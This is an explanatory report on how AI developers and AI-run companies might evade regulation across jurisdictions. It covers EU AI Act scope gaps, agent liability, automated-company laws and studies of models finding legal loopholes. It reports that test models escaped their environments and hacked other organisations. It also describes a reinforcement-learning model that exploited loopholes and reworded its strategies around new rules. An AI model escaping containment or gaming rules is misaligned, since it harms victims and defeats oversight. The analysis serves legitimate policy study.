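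Sama also moderated Facebook posts for Meta from 2019. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued both companies in Kenya in May 2022, alleging exploitation, psychological injury and retaliation for trying to organise a union. In 2023 more than 180 moderators sued after Sama closed the operation and Meta moved the contract to Majorel. They alleged that their dismissals were unlawful and that Majorel had refused to hire former Sama workers.

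Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, because it was a foreign company that did not operate in Kenya and had not employed the moderators. Kenya's employment court disagreed in early 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in September 2024. Sama's role resembles that of a contract research organisation (CRO) in a drug trial, but the judges let the claimants try to prove that Meta was also responsible.

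Cost probably explains the choice of Kenya better than any ban in the United States, although the two are hard to separate. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so no employer could have lawfully paid the Nairobi wages in the United States. But wages are low in most Kenyan industries, not only those where foreign companies are avoiding labour law. Nairobi also had educated workers who spoke English and other languages that Meta needed. Moderation also carried legal risk in the United States, where Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators that the work had damaged their mental health.

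The moderators sued in Kenya, where they had worked, so they did not need an American court to accept their case, as the Kano families did when they sued Pfizer in New York. But the Kenyan rulings did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. If the moderators win damages, they may need Meta's cooperation or a foreign court's help to collect the money, because most of the company's assets are outside Kenya.

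## How far AI laws reach beyond their borders

Kenyan judges had to decide whether they had authority over a foreign technology company. The EU's legislators tried to settle that question in advance, in the article of the AI Act that defines whom the law covers. A lawyer helping a developer avoid the Act would start with that article and look for facts the developer could change without giving up the business it wanted.

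### What brings a company under the EU's AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act connects the law to a company in several ways, and three matter most for work done abroad:

- The company places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time, whether or not it charges.
- The company puts a system into service in the EU, either by supplying it to a customer for first use or by using it there itself.
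- The company is outside the EU, but someone inside uses the output of its system.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The Act covers a deployer based in the EU even if it moves its servers abroad.

None of these triggers depends on where the developer trained the model. A European company that trained a model abroad and sold it at home would have the same duties under the Act as one that trained it in Paris. Copyright may be an exception. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether that law covers training outside the EU.

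The wording on output refers only to AI systems, meaning finished applications. A developer that kept a general-purpose model off the European market could therefore argue that the duties on models did not apply to it, even if a foreign customer used the model to produce text that Europeans read.

The output rule is meant to prevent circumvention. Recital 22, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a European company that sends data lawfully collected in the EU to a contractor abroad. The contractor runs a high-risk system on the data in its own country and sends back only the results. The Act still applies, even though nobody has placed the system on the European market. The recital limits this to output "intended to be used in the Union", whereas Article 2 refers simply to output used there. If a customer forwarded results to Europe without the foreign provider's knowledge,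 the provider would rely on the recital and a regulator would rely on Article 2, which is the binding text.

Applying the Act to a company abroad is easier than inspecting the company. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. If the same company made both a system and the model it is built on, the office can order access to the system and inspect it remotely. A company that refuses an inspection risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. But officials may enter only premises in the EU. If a developer tested a system in a Malaysian data centre, the office would have to rely largely on what the company handed over, much as the FDA relies on documents from a trial site it cannot visit.

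### California and New York

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover companies that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Both laws place their heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. California's law defines a developer, without specifying a location, as someone who has trained or started to train such a model.

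Renting foreign computers would therefore do little to help a developer avoid these laws if its engineers and customers stayed in New York or California. It is harder to apply either law to a model that a foreign company trained abroad and never offered in either state. Such a model would fall outside New York's test, and California would probably have to show that it had some link with the state, even though the definition in California's law does not mention one.

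A company could avoid the laws without relocating by keeping a model just below the threshold for calculations. Splitting the business to stay under the revenue threshold is less promising, because California counts the revenue of affiliated companies together. California also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A developer can therefore have duties in California before it releases anything. Whether the same is true under the EU's Act is disputed.

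### Whether testing counts as exempt research

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research in two ways. The Act does not apply to a system or model developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also does not apply to the research, testing or development of any other system before it is placed on the market or put into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25 confirms that the second exclusion covers commercial product development, and that the product must comply once it reaches the market.

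Drug law takes almost the opposite approach. A company normally needs an ethics committee's approval before it gives a new drug to even one person, and in many countries it also needs a regulator's permission. Under the AI Act, a developer can train and test a model without anyone's approval as long as the model stays off the market. This difference is reasonable if tests can't harm anyone outside the laboratory, but two companies' disclosures in July 2026 cast doubt on that assumption.

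OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that models had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July that the European Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people to monitor developers.

The models in OpenAI's case were unreleased, so a developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply to them. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green politician who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption, and the EU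 to amend the Act if the exemption covers such tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argued that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that has left a controlled environment.

The text gives Uuk's position some support, because the exclusion does not cover real-world testing, though a developer would answer that it had planned a contained test. Even if the exclusion did not apply, one of the triggers in Article 2 would still have to be met. An American company that ran its tests in the United States was not using the model in the EU, so it is hard to see how it put the model into service there. The Commission's suggestion about market placement has a similar difficulty, since placing a model on the market means making it available in Europe. The output rule may fit better when an agent acts on a European target, as in a later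 incident, reported by MLex, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website. But a court would still have to accept that the victim of an attack "uses" the agent's output.

The AI Office appears able to do more than impose fines. The July amendment sets out what the office must do before it prohibits or restricts a system on a national market, so it evidently has that power over some systems. The Commission had also sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, believed the office could only impose fines and so doubted that a finding against the companies would matter much, which seems too pessimistic.

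The breadth of the exemption could affect where developers test. If it is broad, a developer can run dangerous tests in Paris as freely as anywhere else and has no reason to leave. A narrow exemption would protect people better but would also give developers a reason to test outside Europe, unless the triggers cover tests there too.

### Three tiers of avoision

Yew and colleagues read the whole Act in this adversarial way. They include a strategy only if it obeys the letter of the Act, defeats its purpose and saves the company money. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs, so the last condition is easy to meet. Because the Act's fines are large, avoiding the rules lawfully can be cheaper than complying with them or breaking them.

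They sort the strategies into three tiers by the part of the Act a company exploits. The table gives one example of each, with a precedent.

| Tier | Example | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the Act does not apply at all | A company runs its AI outside the EU, and a person there uses the output to make a decision about someone in the EU. | When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals instead. |
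| Exemptions: the Act excuses the work | A company moves work into its research division, knowing that some of the results will probably end up in commercial products. | Companies have used datasets commercially that were meant only for research. |
| Categories: lighter duties apply | A developer uses a large model to train a smaller one that stays below 10^25 calculations, the level above which the Act presumes a systemic risk. | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, which had easier environmental rules. |

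Only the example from the first tier requires the company to do anything abroad. The company would have to argue that a person's decision reached Europe but the AI's output did not. Recital 22 was written to prevent this kind of move, and the argument would be weak if the person approved whatever the AI recommended. Yew and colleagues cite research showing that people often rely too heavily on such advice. A company could afford to pay people to review output for a few valuable decisions, such as those on large loans, but not for a chatbot with millions of users.

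An American case suggests that courts may not give much weight to where computers are located. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address. The ruling concerned where the data came from, so it would help less against a developer who used foreign data on foreign computers.

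The research strategy mostly delays compliance, since any resulting product must comply when it goes on sale. A company could still gain from the delay, for example by securing patents and scarce researchers before its competitors. Staying below the calculation threshold works for longer, and a developer can do it without leaving Europe. This may be harmless if the smaller model is less dangerous, but distillation can produce small models that perform nearly as well as large ones.

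The taxonomy shows where the Act's wording leaves gaps, but not how often companies use them. No court had interpreted the Act when Yew and colleagues wrote, and they accept that future rulings could show that some strategies are implausible. They suggest that legislators state explicitly that adding a human or a layer of ordinary software does not take a system outside the Act.

### Health data from abroad

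Rules on a finished product can also fail to protect the people whose data were used to make it. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues argue that the EU regulates the quality of the data used to train medical AI but not whether developers gathered them ethically abroad. Developers need large sets of patient records, which are hard to obtain in Europe. Hospitals keep records in incompatible formats, data owners charge high prices, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, prohibits the use of health data except in limited cases. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues conclude that companies have a reason to collect data in poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, where privacy law is often weaker or poorly enforced.

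They then examine three EU laws and find that none prevents this:

- The AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems, which include most medical AI, to be relevant, representative and free of errors. It sets no ethical standard for collecting them outside the EU.
- The GDPR, as they read it, does not protect people outside the EU unless a company specifically targets them.
- The Medical Devices Regulation makes clinical investigations follow the Declaration of Helsinki, but not every AI device needs such an investigation, and the rule does not cover records from health apps or commercial partners.

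A company that tests a drug in Kenya must state that the trial met European ethical requirements before it can sell the drug in the EU, but a company that trains a diagnostic tool on Kenyan records does not have to make an equivalent statement about how it got the records. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues propose that market access for such tools should likewise depend on ethical data collection.

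Their reading of the GDPR is open to challenge, however. They note that the law covers processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU". That test depends on where the company is, not where the patients live, so a firm that analysed Kenyan records at its Berlin office could well have to comply. The gap is clearer when a separate company collects the records in Kenya and an American developer trains the model. The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to have procedures covering where their data came from and why it was originally collected. Those procedures might help a regulator notice unethical collection, even though the Act gives it no ethical standard to apply.

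The scale of the practice is undocumented. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues partly concede this, writing that its full scope is "difficult to trace" because developers keep their data sources and contracts confidential. They cite research on large-scale collection of personal data in Africa, but some of their examples, such as Facebook's free internet service in more than twenty African countries, do not involve health data. They acknowledge that these examples may not result from EU regulation either. Companies could also have a good reason to collect African data, since a tool trained only on European patients may work badly elsewhere.

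The AI Act's data rules can hardly have caused much of this collection so far, because the July amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR, in force since 2018, is a more plausible cause. Researchers could test the argument by comparing where medical AI developers obtained their data before and after 2018, but the developers would first have to disclose their sources.

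### Who answers when an agent acts on its own

An AI agent may make a decision that nobody at the company using it expected. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examine who is then responsible under British and European rules on data protection, financial services and online platforms, and under the AI Act. They distinguish goal autonomy, which only the user has, from solution autonomy, which the agent has because it chooses how to reach the goal. That choice includes where to do the work, so an agent could pick a country that its user had never considered.

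Regulators usually hold a company responsible for a risk because they assume its staff can foresee and control it. With an AI agent, the knowledge needed to do so is split among several companies. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it. A customer that understands its own business may still be unaware of those weaknesses, and firms in between that adapt the model have only some of this information.

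Responsibility for an agent's actions is clearest under data protection law. Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to process personal data must achieve set outcomes and be able to prove it. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an agent is itself such a decision, so its user cannot blame the agent. Regulators have applied the same reasoning to less autonomous systems. French, British, Italian and Greek authorities held Clearview AI responsible for software that had collected more than three billion images of faces. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the tax authority's defence that no person had decided to discriminate when its scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. If an agent copied patient records to a badly protected server abroad, the company using it would probably be responsible too.

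British financial firms must also achieve set outcomes, and some senior managers are personally responsible for them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the firms, has suggested it would probably not accept an AI's autonomy as a defence. But a 2026 review for the FCA acknowledged that regulators may struggle to identify a responsible person, and left this problem to a future reform of liability law.

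Responsibility is least certain for online platforms, because the rules assume that a user supplied the content. Ofcom, the British regulator, could investigate whether the social network X had assessed the risk of its users seeing illegal AI-generated images, but it had no power to investigate the creation of such images by the separate Grok service. Reed and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to promote its business. The agent decides what to post and has the platform's own AI write it, so it is unclear whether any user generated the content.

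The AI Act gives developers and users different duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document training and testing, and if their models pose systemic risks, they must also evaluate the models and reduce those risks. Organisations that use high-risk systems must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, check their input data, keep logs and suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Most of these are duties to take care, so a company could fulfil them and still use an agent that caused harm. The July amendment also postponed the duties on users of high-risk systems.

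Even the strict regimes are milder in practice. Regulators often treat a company leniently if it followed their guidance, and they find it hard to justify a severe penalty for one failure in a well-run system. Reed and colleagues estimate that the real standard is closer to due diligence than to absolute liability. They also identify a perverse incentive for companies to monitor their agents less, because close monitoring produces evidence that a company knew about a problem, whereas a company that barely looks can plausibly claim ignorance. A user who benefits from cheap foreign computing would have little reason to ask where the agent found it.

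Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and judge an agent by whether it performed at least as well as a person would have. They would also regulate the developer and the firms between developer and user. Microsoft funded the research and sells AI to regulated companies, so it has an interest in where responsibility falls, though regulating suppliers would add to its own duties. Britain already has a way to regulate suppliers in finance, because the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure would threaten the financial system. Many AI suppliers are foreign, however, and Reed and colleagues expect that those suppliers' governments may object.

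These answers all assume that someone has broken a rule. If the home country restricts training only within its own territory, an agent that trains a model on computers it rents abroad has broken no home rule, and neither has its user or developer. If a rule does apply, the user is the most likely to be held responsible, provided a regulator can find a person or company behind the agent. Finding one would be harder for an entity without human owners.

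Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may settle on the same strategy without any of their users agreeing to it, and they give sudden movements in financial markets as an example. Agents could settle on the same jurisdiction in this way. If a widely used model treated one country as the cheapest place for a certain kind of work, thousands of users could end up sending work there, and a regulator looking for a deliberate scheme would not find one.

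## Places that invite AI-run companies

An AI agent can choose a country and place an order, but the law does not normally let it own money or be a party to a contract. When an agent rents computers abroad, the contract is with the person or business it acts for, so a regulator who traces the payment should eventually find that person or business. If the agent controlled a company, the company could hold the money, sign the rental agreement and be the party that a victim sues.

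People already use companies to distance themselves from restricted work, as the Chinese developer in Malaysia did. The founders of an AI-run company could even truthfully deny having made its decisions.

A company also limits what its owners can lose, normally to the money they put in. This changes the invented example in which a developer saves $7 million by moving restricted work abroad and risks a $20 million penalty. Suppose a separate company with only $1 million does the work, an agent sets everything up for $0.2 million, and no court makes the owner pay the rest of the penalty. If the work needs no home market, moving it costs at most $1.2 million even if the penalty is certain. That is less than the $7 million saved, so catching more offenders would not keep the work at home. The threat of losing the home market would still deter a developer that needs it, because limited liability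 does not protect future sales.

### Software in control of an ordinary company

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already lets software run a company. The argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can set most of its rules in a private operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

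1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The agreement gives the software's decisions legal effect, so the software can use the LLC's power to own property, sign contracts and sue without becoming a legal person itself. The software need not be very intelligent, but the LLC would need some way to hire a lawyer to avoid losing lawsuits by default.

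Matt Scherer, another legal scholar, objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left. Bayern replies that lawyers once regarded single-owner companies as a loophole too. The founder could also avoid the problem by creating two LLCs that own each other and then leaving both. Bayern expects that if even one state's courts accepted the technique, other states would almost certainly recognise the resulting companies.

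In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that software can control an LLC and considers this dangerous. A company's place of registration generally determines who may control it and what it must disclose, even if it does all its business elsewhere. If one state tightened its rules, a company could form a second company in a laxer state, transfer its assets there and dissolve, without moving any equipment.

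Governments also compete for company registrations, so a legislature that banned control by software would lose registrations to other places and might achieve little. Bayern thinks legislatures could repeal the provisions that allow such control, but LoPucki thinks competition makes repeal practically impossible and describes the result as a race to no meaningful regulation.

Anonymity makes enforcement harder. LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. LoPucki also filed a 2016 annual report for a Delaware corporation without naming a director, and the state kept listing it as in good standing.

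In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring many companies to report their real owners to the federal government. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from this requirement.

Both scholars show what the statutes may permit, but neither shows that software has taken control of a company in this way. LoPucki predicts that such companies would do best in crime, because no one can imprison an algorithm. This prediction assumes that an agent can earn money and avoid the police for long periods without help. Criminals can also get much of the same protection from an anonymous company run by a person, so it is unclear how much the software would add.

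### Argentina's bill

Argentine law does not currently recognise a company without people behind it, according to El Cronista. On 29 May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill to replace its 1972 companies law. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that officials presented "non-human corporations" as one of three attractions for technology investors, along with a low corporate tax rate and no regulation of AI itself.

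The government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) lets a company of any type become an "Automated" company if it conducts its ordinary business through AI agents or other autonomous software, without employees. The company must declare this in its articles and include "Automated" in its name, so that people who deal with it know what it is. It is liable with its own assets for harm its software causes.

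The draft defines a company as an arrangement between "one or more persons", although The Next Web describes these companies as needing no shareholders. Those persons can be other companies, and one single-member company may own another, so several companies could separate a human owner from the agent. Limited liability companies and companies with shares must publish the names of their members and managers when they form, but simple companies, which need not register, do not have to. The draft also bans front men and makes them personally liable without limit, which should discourage people from lending their names to an agent.

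The bill also creates a second form, modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which operates through code on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. This is the more autonomous of the two, yet it requires more people:

- **Human representative:** Only people can manage the company, and one must represent it in acts that need a person's signature.
- **Promoter:** The person who sets up the company is liable without limit for its obligations during formation. That liability ends once the company is properly registered, so it does not cover later debts.
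- **Compliance officer:** A person must take this role wherever rules against money laundering apply.

A court could order the owners of any company to pay if they used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof that they meant to cause harm. But courts must apply this power narrowly. They could also dissolve a company whose main and continuing business was criminal. Training a model without a foreign licence would probably not be grounds for dissolution unless Argentina also treated it as a crime.

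Another provision could make the law harder to tighten later. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, by the Argentine law firm Marval, explains that the bill would bar public registries from issuing rules that restrict what the law allows. A registrar worried about automated companies therefore could not require a human supervisor or minimum insurance.

### The exchange between Harari and Milei

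The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable person creates the gap that company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei replied on 18 June in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than ordinary ones, there is more reason to make them companies, because victims need to know which assets they can claim.

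This reply is persuasive only if the company has assets. The provision on automated companies requires neither minimum capital nor insurance, so an owner could leave very little money in the company. Milei compares having a company to sue with having "no protection at all", but without a separate company, a victim could often sue the person or business using the agent, who may have far more money.

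Milei and Harari also disagreed about deterrence. According to Milei, Harari thinks an AI may behave recklessly because nobody can send it to prison, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, its equivalent of death. Milei thinks these claims contradict each other, and suggests that an AI manager with so much to lose would be unusually careful.

An agent facing bankruptcy might, however, cheat to stay solvent. Even if the company did go bankrupt, its owner could put the same AI model in charge of a new one the next day. Neither side has evidence about how such firms would behave, since no jurisdiction has tested them at scale.

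Harari based his historical warning on the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had used as a favourable comparison. The company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region. Milei answered that the Dutch state had given the company powers of government and war, whereas a court could dissolve an AI-run company or seize its assets. This answers the comparison with a colonial empire well, but it does not explain who would pay for harm that exceeds an AI-run company's assets.

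Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, also opposed the plan, arguing that an AI agent deserves no more legal standing than a laptop. But the bill would give legal personhood to the company, not to the agent that runs it.

### The bill in Congress

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible for deregulation, defended the bill before the Senate on 24 June. He argued that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled. The governing party revived it in committee on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

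Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General* summarises that day's hearing. The company lawyer Ricardo Nissen agreed that the 1972 law needed changing but said the bill would only protect business owners from liability. Matías Álvarez, the head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit, said it would strengthen controls on money laundering. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, complained that founders leave Argentina because Delaware's laws suit them better. So competition for registrations was an explicit argument for the bill, as LoPucki's theory would predict, although Heredia Querro was talking about modern company law in general.

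The committee met again on 19 August. La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026) reports that its vice-president, Senator Daniel Bensusán, warned that nobody would answer for harm caused by AI companies. His warning overstates the text's effect, because the company itself would be liable and a court could sometimes hold its owners liable too.

Milei's plan was still a bill on 27 September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void with no precedent in the world. A rival proposal in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies, but its title includes "human responsibility" and it has rules on identifying real owners. Even legislators who want more human responsibility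 may therefore accept some version of the automated company.

### Próspera's registry

Próspera, the semi-autonomous zone in Honduras where clinics sell unapproved gene therapies, already lets agents register companies. According to Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents*, an agent can complete the whole registration through a public interface designed for software. The zone also offers a connection that lets Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, check companies' status and draft applications.

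Próspera describes this as "legal personality, not personhood", meaning that the agent acts through a company and gains no rights itself. An agent's application goes through the same checks as a person's, covering identity, international sanctions and beneficial ownership (who ultimately owns or controls the company). If the checks work as described, an agent can handle the paperwork, but a person must still ultimately own or control the company.

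The zone has an interest in attracting registrations, and its description includes no figures on how many companies agents have formed or how many applications the zone has refused. Honduras's Supreme Court has also declared such zones unconstitutional, so a foreign bank or court might hesitate to recognise a company registered there.

### Delaware's supervised entity

More than a million businesses have registered in Delaware, so its plans are more influential than a small zone's. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, whose daily affairs an agent would manage. The company could own property, take on debts, and sue or be sued.

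Each AIC would have one member, either a person or another company, who must keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only after failing to fund it or using it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The AIC would also have to keep a log of its activities.

AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of new rules. A committee including the state's attorney general and chief justice would decide which ones to admit. An AIC would have to tell anyone it does business with that it is part of a trial and explain how to complain. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. AICs could not engage in banking, and the scheme would end after 30 months.

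The proposal requires an AIC to have a member, money and a log, so it is stricter than ordinary LLC law as Bayern interprets it. An owner who wanted to hide would have little reason to apply. Delaware could therefore learn about cooperative companies from the trial, but little about those most likely to seek a lax jurisdiction.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that such businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if the United States does not give them an accountable home. They do not name a business that has done so. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that both have an interest in the outcome. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading work on the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Delaware official who would help run the scheme.

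Other critics focus on the protection for owners. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. The law professor Ann Lipton doubts that the AIC would protect owners as intended. If she is right, the plan may attract few companies but would do less to weaken accountability. Legislators will probably not see a bill until 2027.

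### States that deny personhood to AI

By contrast, the American states of Idaho (in 2022) and Utah (in 2024) passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws do not clearly prevent the arrangement Bayern describes, because the legal person there is the LLC, not the software.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address the arrangement more directly by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. But states generally accept the company law of the place where a business is registered, so an Ohio ban might not affect the internal management of a Delaware company. LoPucki expected any single state to face this problem.

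### The claim about Manfred

In 2026 the developers of an agent called Manfred announced that it had formed its own company. Da Costa reports in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* that Justice Conder, who works on ClawBank, the project behind the agent, called Manfred the first agent known to have started and completed the legal process autonomously. Posts in Manfred's name listed an insured bank account, a digital wallet and an employer identification number (EIN), which the US tax agency issues to businesses.

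The EIN gives reason to doubt that no person took part. The tax agency requires a company applying for one to name a responsible individual with a taxpayer number, so someone must have let Manfred's application use their identity, unless the application was false. da Costa does not identify that person or explain what they signed or approved, and attributes the account of the filing to the developers.

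An agent may well have completed the filing while a person supplied the identity and accepted the legal obligations. In that case, the filing would not show that an agent can create a company without a legally responsible person. It would still matter for moving restricted work, because having an agent do the paperwork would make a foreign company cheaper to set up.

### Whether regulators gain a named party

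Milei and the Delaware paper argue that giving AI-run businesses a legal form makes them easier to hold to account. To test this claim, the table shows whom a regulator could find after an AI-run company caused harm, and who might have to pay once the company's own money ran out.

| Type of company | Whom a regulator could find | Who might pay the rest |
|---|---|---|
| LLC without members | The founder, if any record names one | Probably nobody |
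| Argentina's Automated company | The members and managers named when it formed, unless it is a simple company | Owners who used it to break the law |
| Argentina's DAO | The human managers, promoter and any compliance officer | Managers, for their own misconduct |
| Delaware's AIC | Its single member | The member, after fraud, a wilful violation or a failure to fund it |
| Próspera's company | The owners identified in its checks | Unclear from the zone's description |

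In principle, the new company forms would generally give regulators more names than an anonymous LLC does. But anonymous LLCs would still be available, so an operator who wants to avoid scrutiny could choose one. A name is also of limited use if the company has no money and its owner is not liable. Delaware's funding requirement addresses this problem better than Argentina's bill does, provided the committee sets the amount high enough for the risks of each business.

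A company registered in a permissive place must still follow the law where it operates. Bayern accepts that a company without members would still face outside regulation, and LoPucki notes that governments can seize local assets or make compliance a condition of doing business. An Automated company from Buenos Aires that sold an AI system in the EU would have the same duties under the AI Act as any other foreign provider.

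Rules that depend on ownership are more vulnerable. The American chip rule of November 2026 considers where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. Two LLCs that owned each other would have no obvious parent, which could make both tests harder to apply. Investigators would then have to find out who had set up the companies, paid for the work or received the model.

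A company that rents computers may have few local assets to seize, especially if it keeps its money in cryptocurrency. Authorities in the host country can still order the data centre to stop serving the company, even if they cannot find an owner.

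## What tests and incidents show about AI agents themselves

A company run by an AI agent can hold money and sign contracts abroad, but it can move restricted work only if the agent can find a gap in the law, set up in a host country and do the work there. Those abilities are enough when a user orders the move. An agent that moves work unasked must also tend to pick lax jurisdictions when that helps it reach its goal.

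### Finding a legal gap

In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has fixed it. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) applies the idea to law. A legal zero-day is an undiscovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption as soon as someone notices it, without a court case, and takes weeks or months to repair. The paper's main example is Australia's citizenship crisis of 2017. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but several members had not realised that another country's law made them citizens there. The discovery forced the deputy prime minister to resign and disrupted the government for about 18 months.

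Volunteer lawyers planted such flaws in real statutes to test whether AI models could find them. Each lawyer chose a familiar law, found a clause that the rest depended on, and altered it so that it still looked plausible but no longer worked. In one of these puzzles, slightly narrower definitions legalized conduct that anyone would expect the statute to forbid. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write. The models played reviewers in the Australian government's drafting office and had to identify the flaw and explain why it mattered.

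Of the six models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 10% of answers correct, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored lowest, with just under 2%. The 95% confidence interval for the top score is plus or minus 13.5 percentage points, so it includes zero and the scores of all the other models. An AI judge graded the answers against the lawyers' explanations. Its grades matched those of human experts on all 25 answers used to check it, but that is a small sample, and the judge, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the models tested.

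These scores are weak evidence about today's models, because all six models tested date from the first half of 2025 and AI has improved greatly since. The puzzles were easier than real legal research because lawyers had shortened the statutes to the relevant sections, but harder because the models could not search the internet and only the planted flaw counted as a correct answer.

Finding a jurisdictional gap may also take much less skill than finding a hidden drafting error. The Chinese company that trained a model in Malaysia relied on a gap that American officials had acknowledged since 2009. An agent could find such a gap by reading what regulators and law firms publish.

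Tax law is a closer comparison, because tax advisers look for gaps on purpose. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American schemes for reducing tax. For each one, they gave models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, but not the scheme. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, as would seven from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new, since a thorough search of court decisions and tax authority documents found nothing like it.

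Those two models date from 2024, and the same study found that newer ones were poor at recognising schemes that could not work. The researchers altered one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme would certainly fail, but Claude 4 rated 20 of them potentially viable. An agent with this weakness could break the law by following a scheme it had wrongly judged to be lawful.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real rules that institutions had amended after someone exploited them. They removed the amendments and trained a model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score. They showed the model the rules and how it would earn points, but did not tell it to look for loopholes. Its strategies covered 61% of the loopholes that the real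 amendments had closed.

Each time the model exploited a loophole, the simulation added a rule against it. In longer runs, the model's later strategies often kept the same mechanism but changed enough to satisfy the new rule's wording. This is very close to avoision, the gray area between legal avoidance and illegal evasion.

Most of this ability did not come from training. Without it, the model found 54% of the loopholes in the same number of answers. Some of the loopholes may also have appeared in the model's earlier training data, because all of them are publicly documented. On 20 invented systems with planted loopholes, the trained model found 52%, about the same as the best method without training. The study was done entirely in simulations scored by another AI model, and it used fairly small models with freely downloadable weights.

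One of the 32 historical cases, the "Texas two-step", resembles a choice of jurisdiction. A company uses Texas law to split off its liabilities into a new company, which then files for bankruptcy. The 61% is an average over all 32 cases, so it does not show how the model did on this one.

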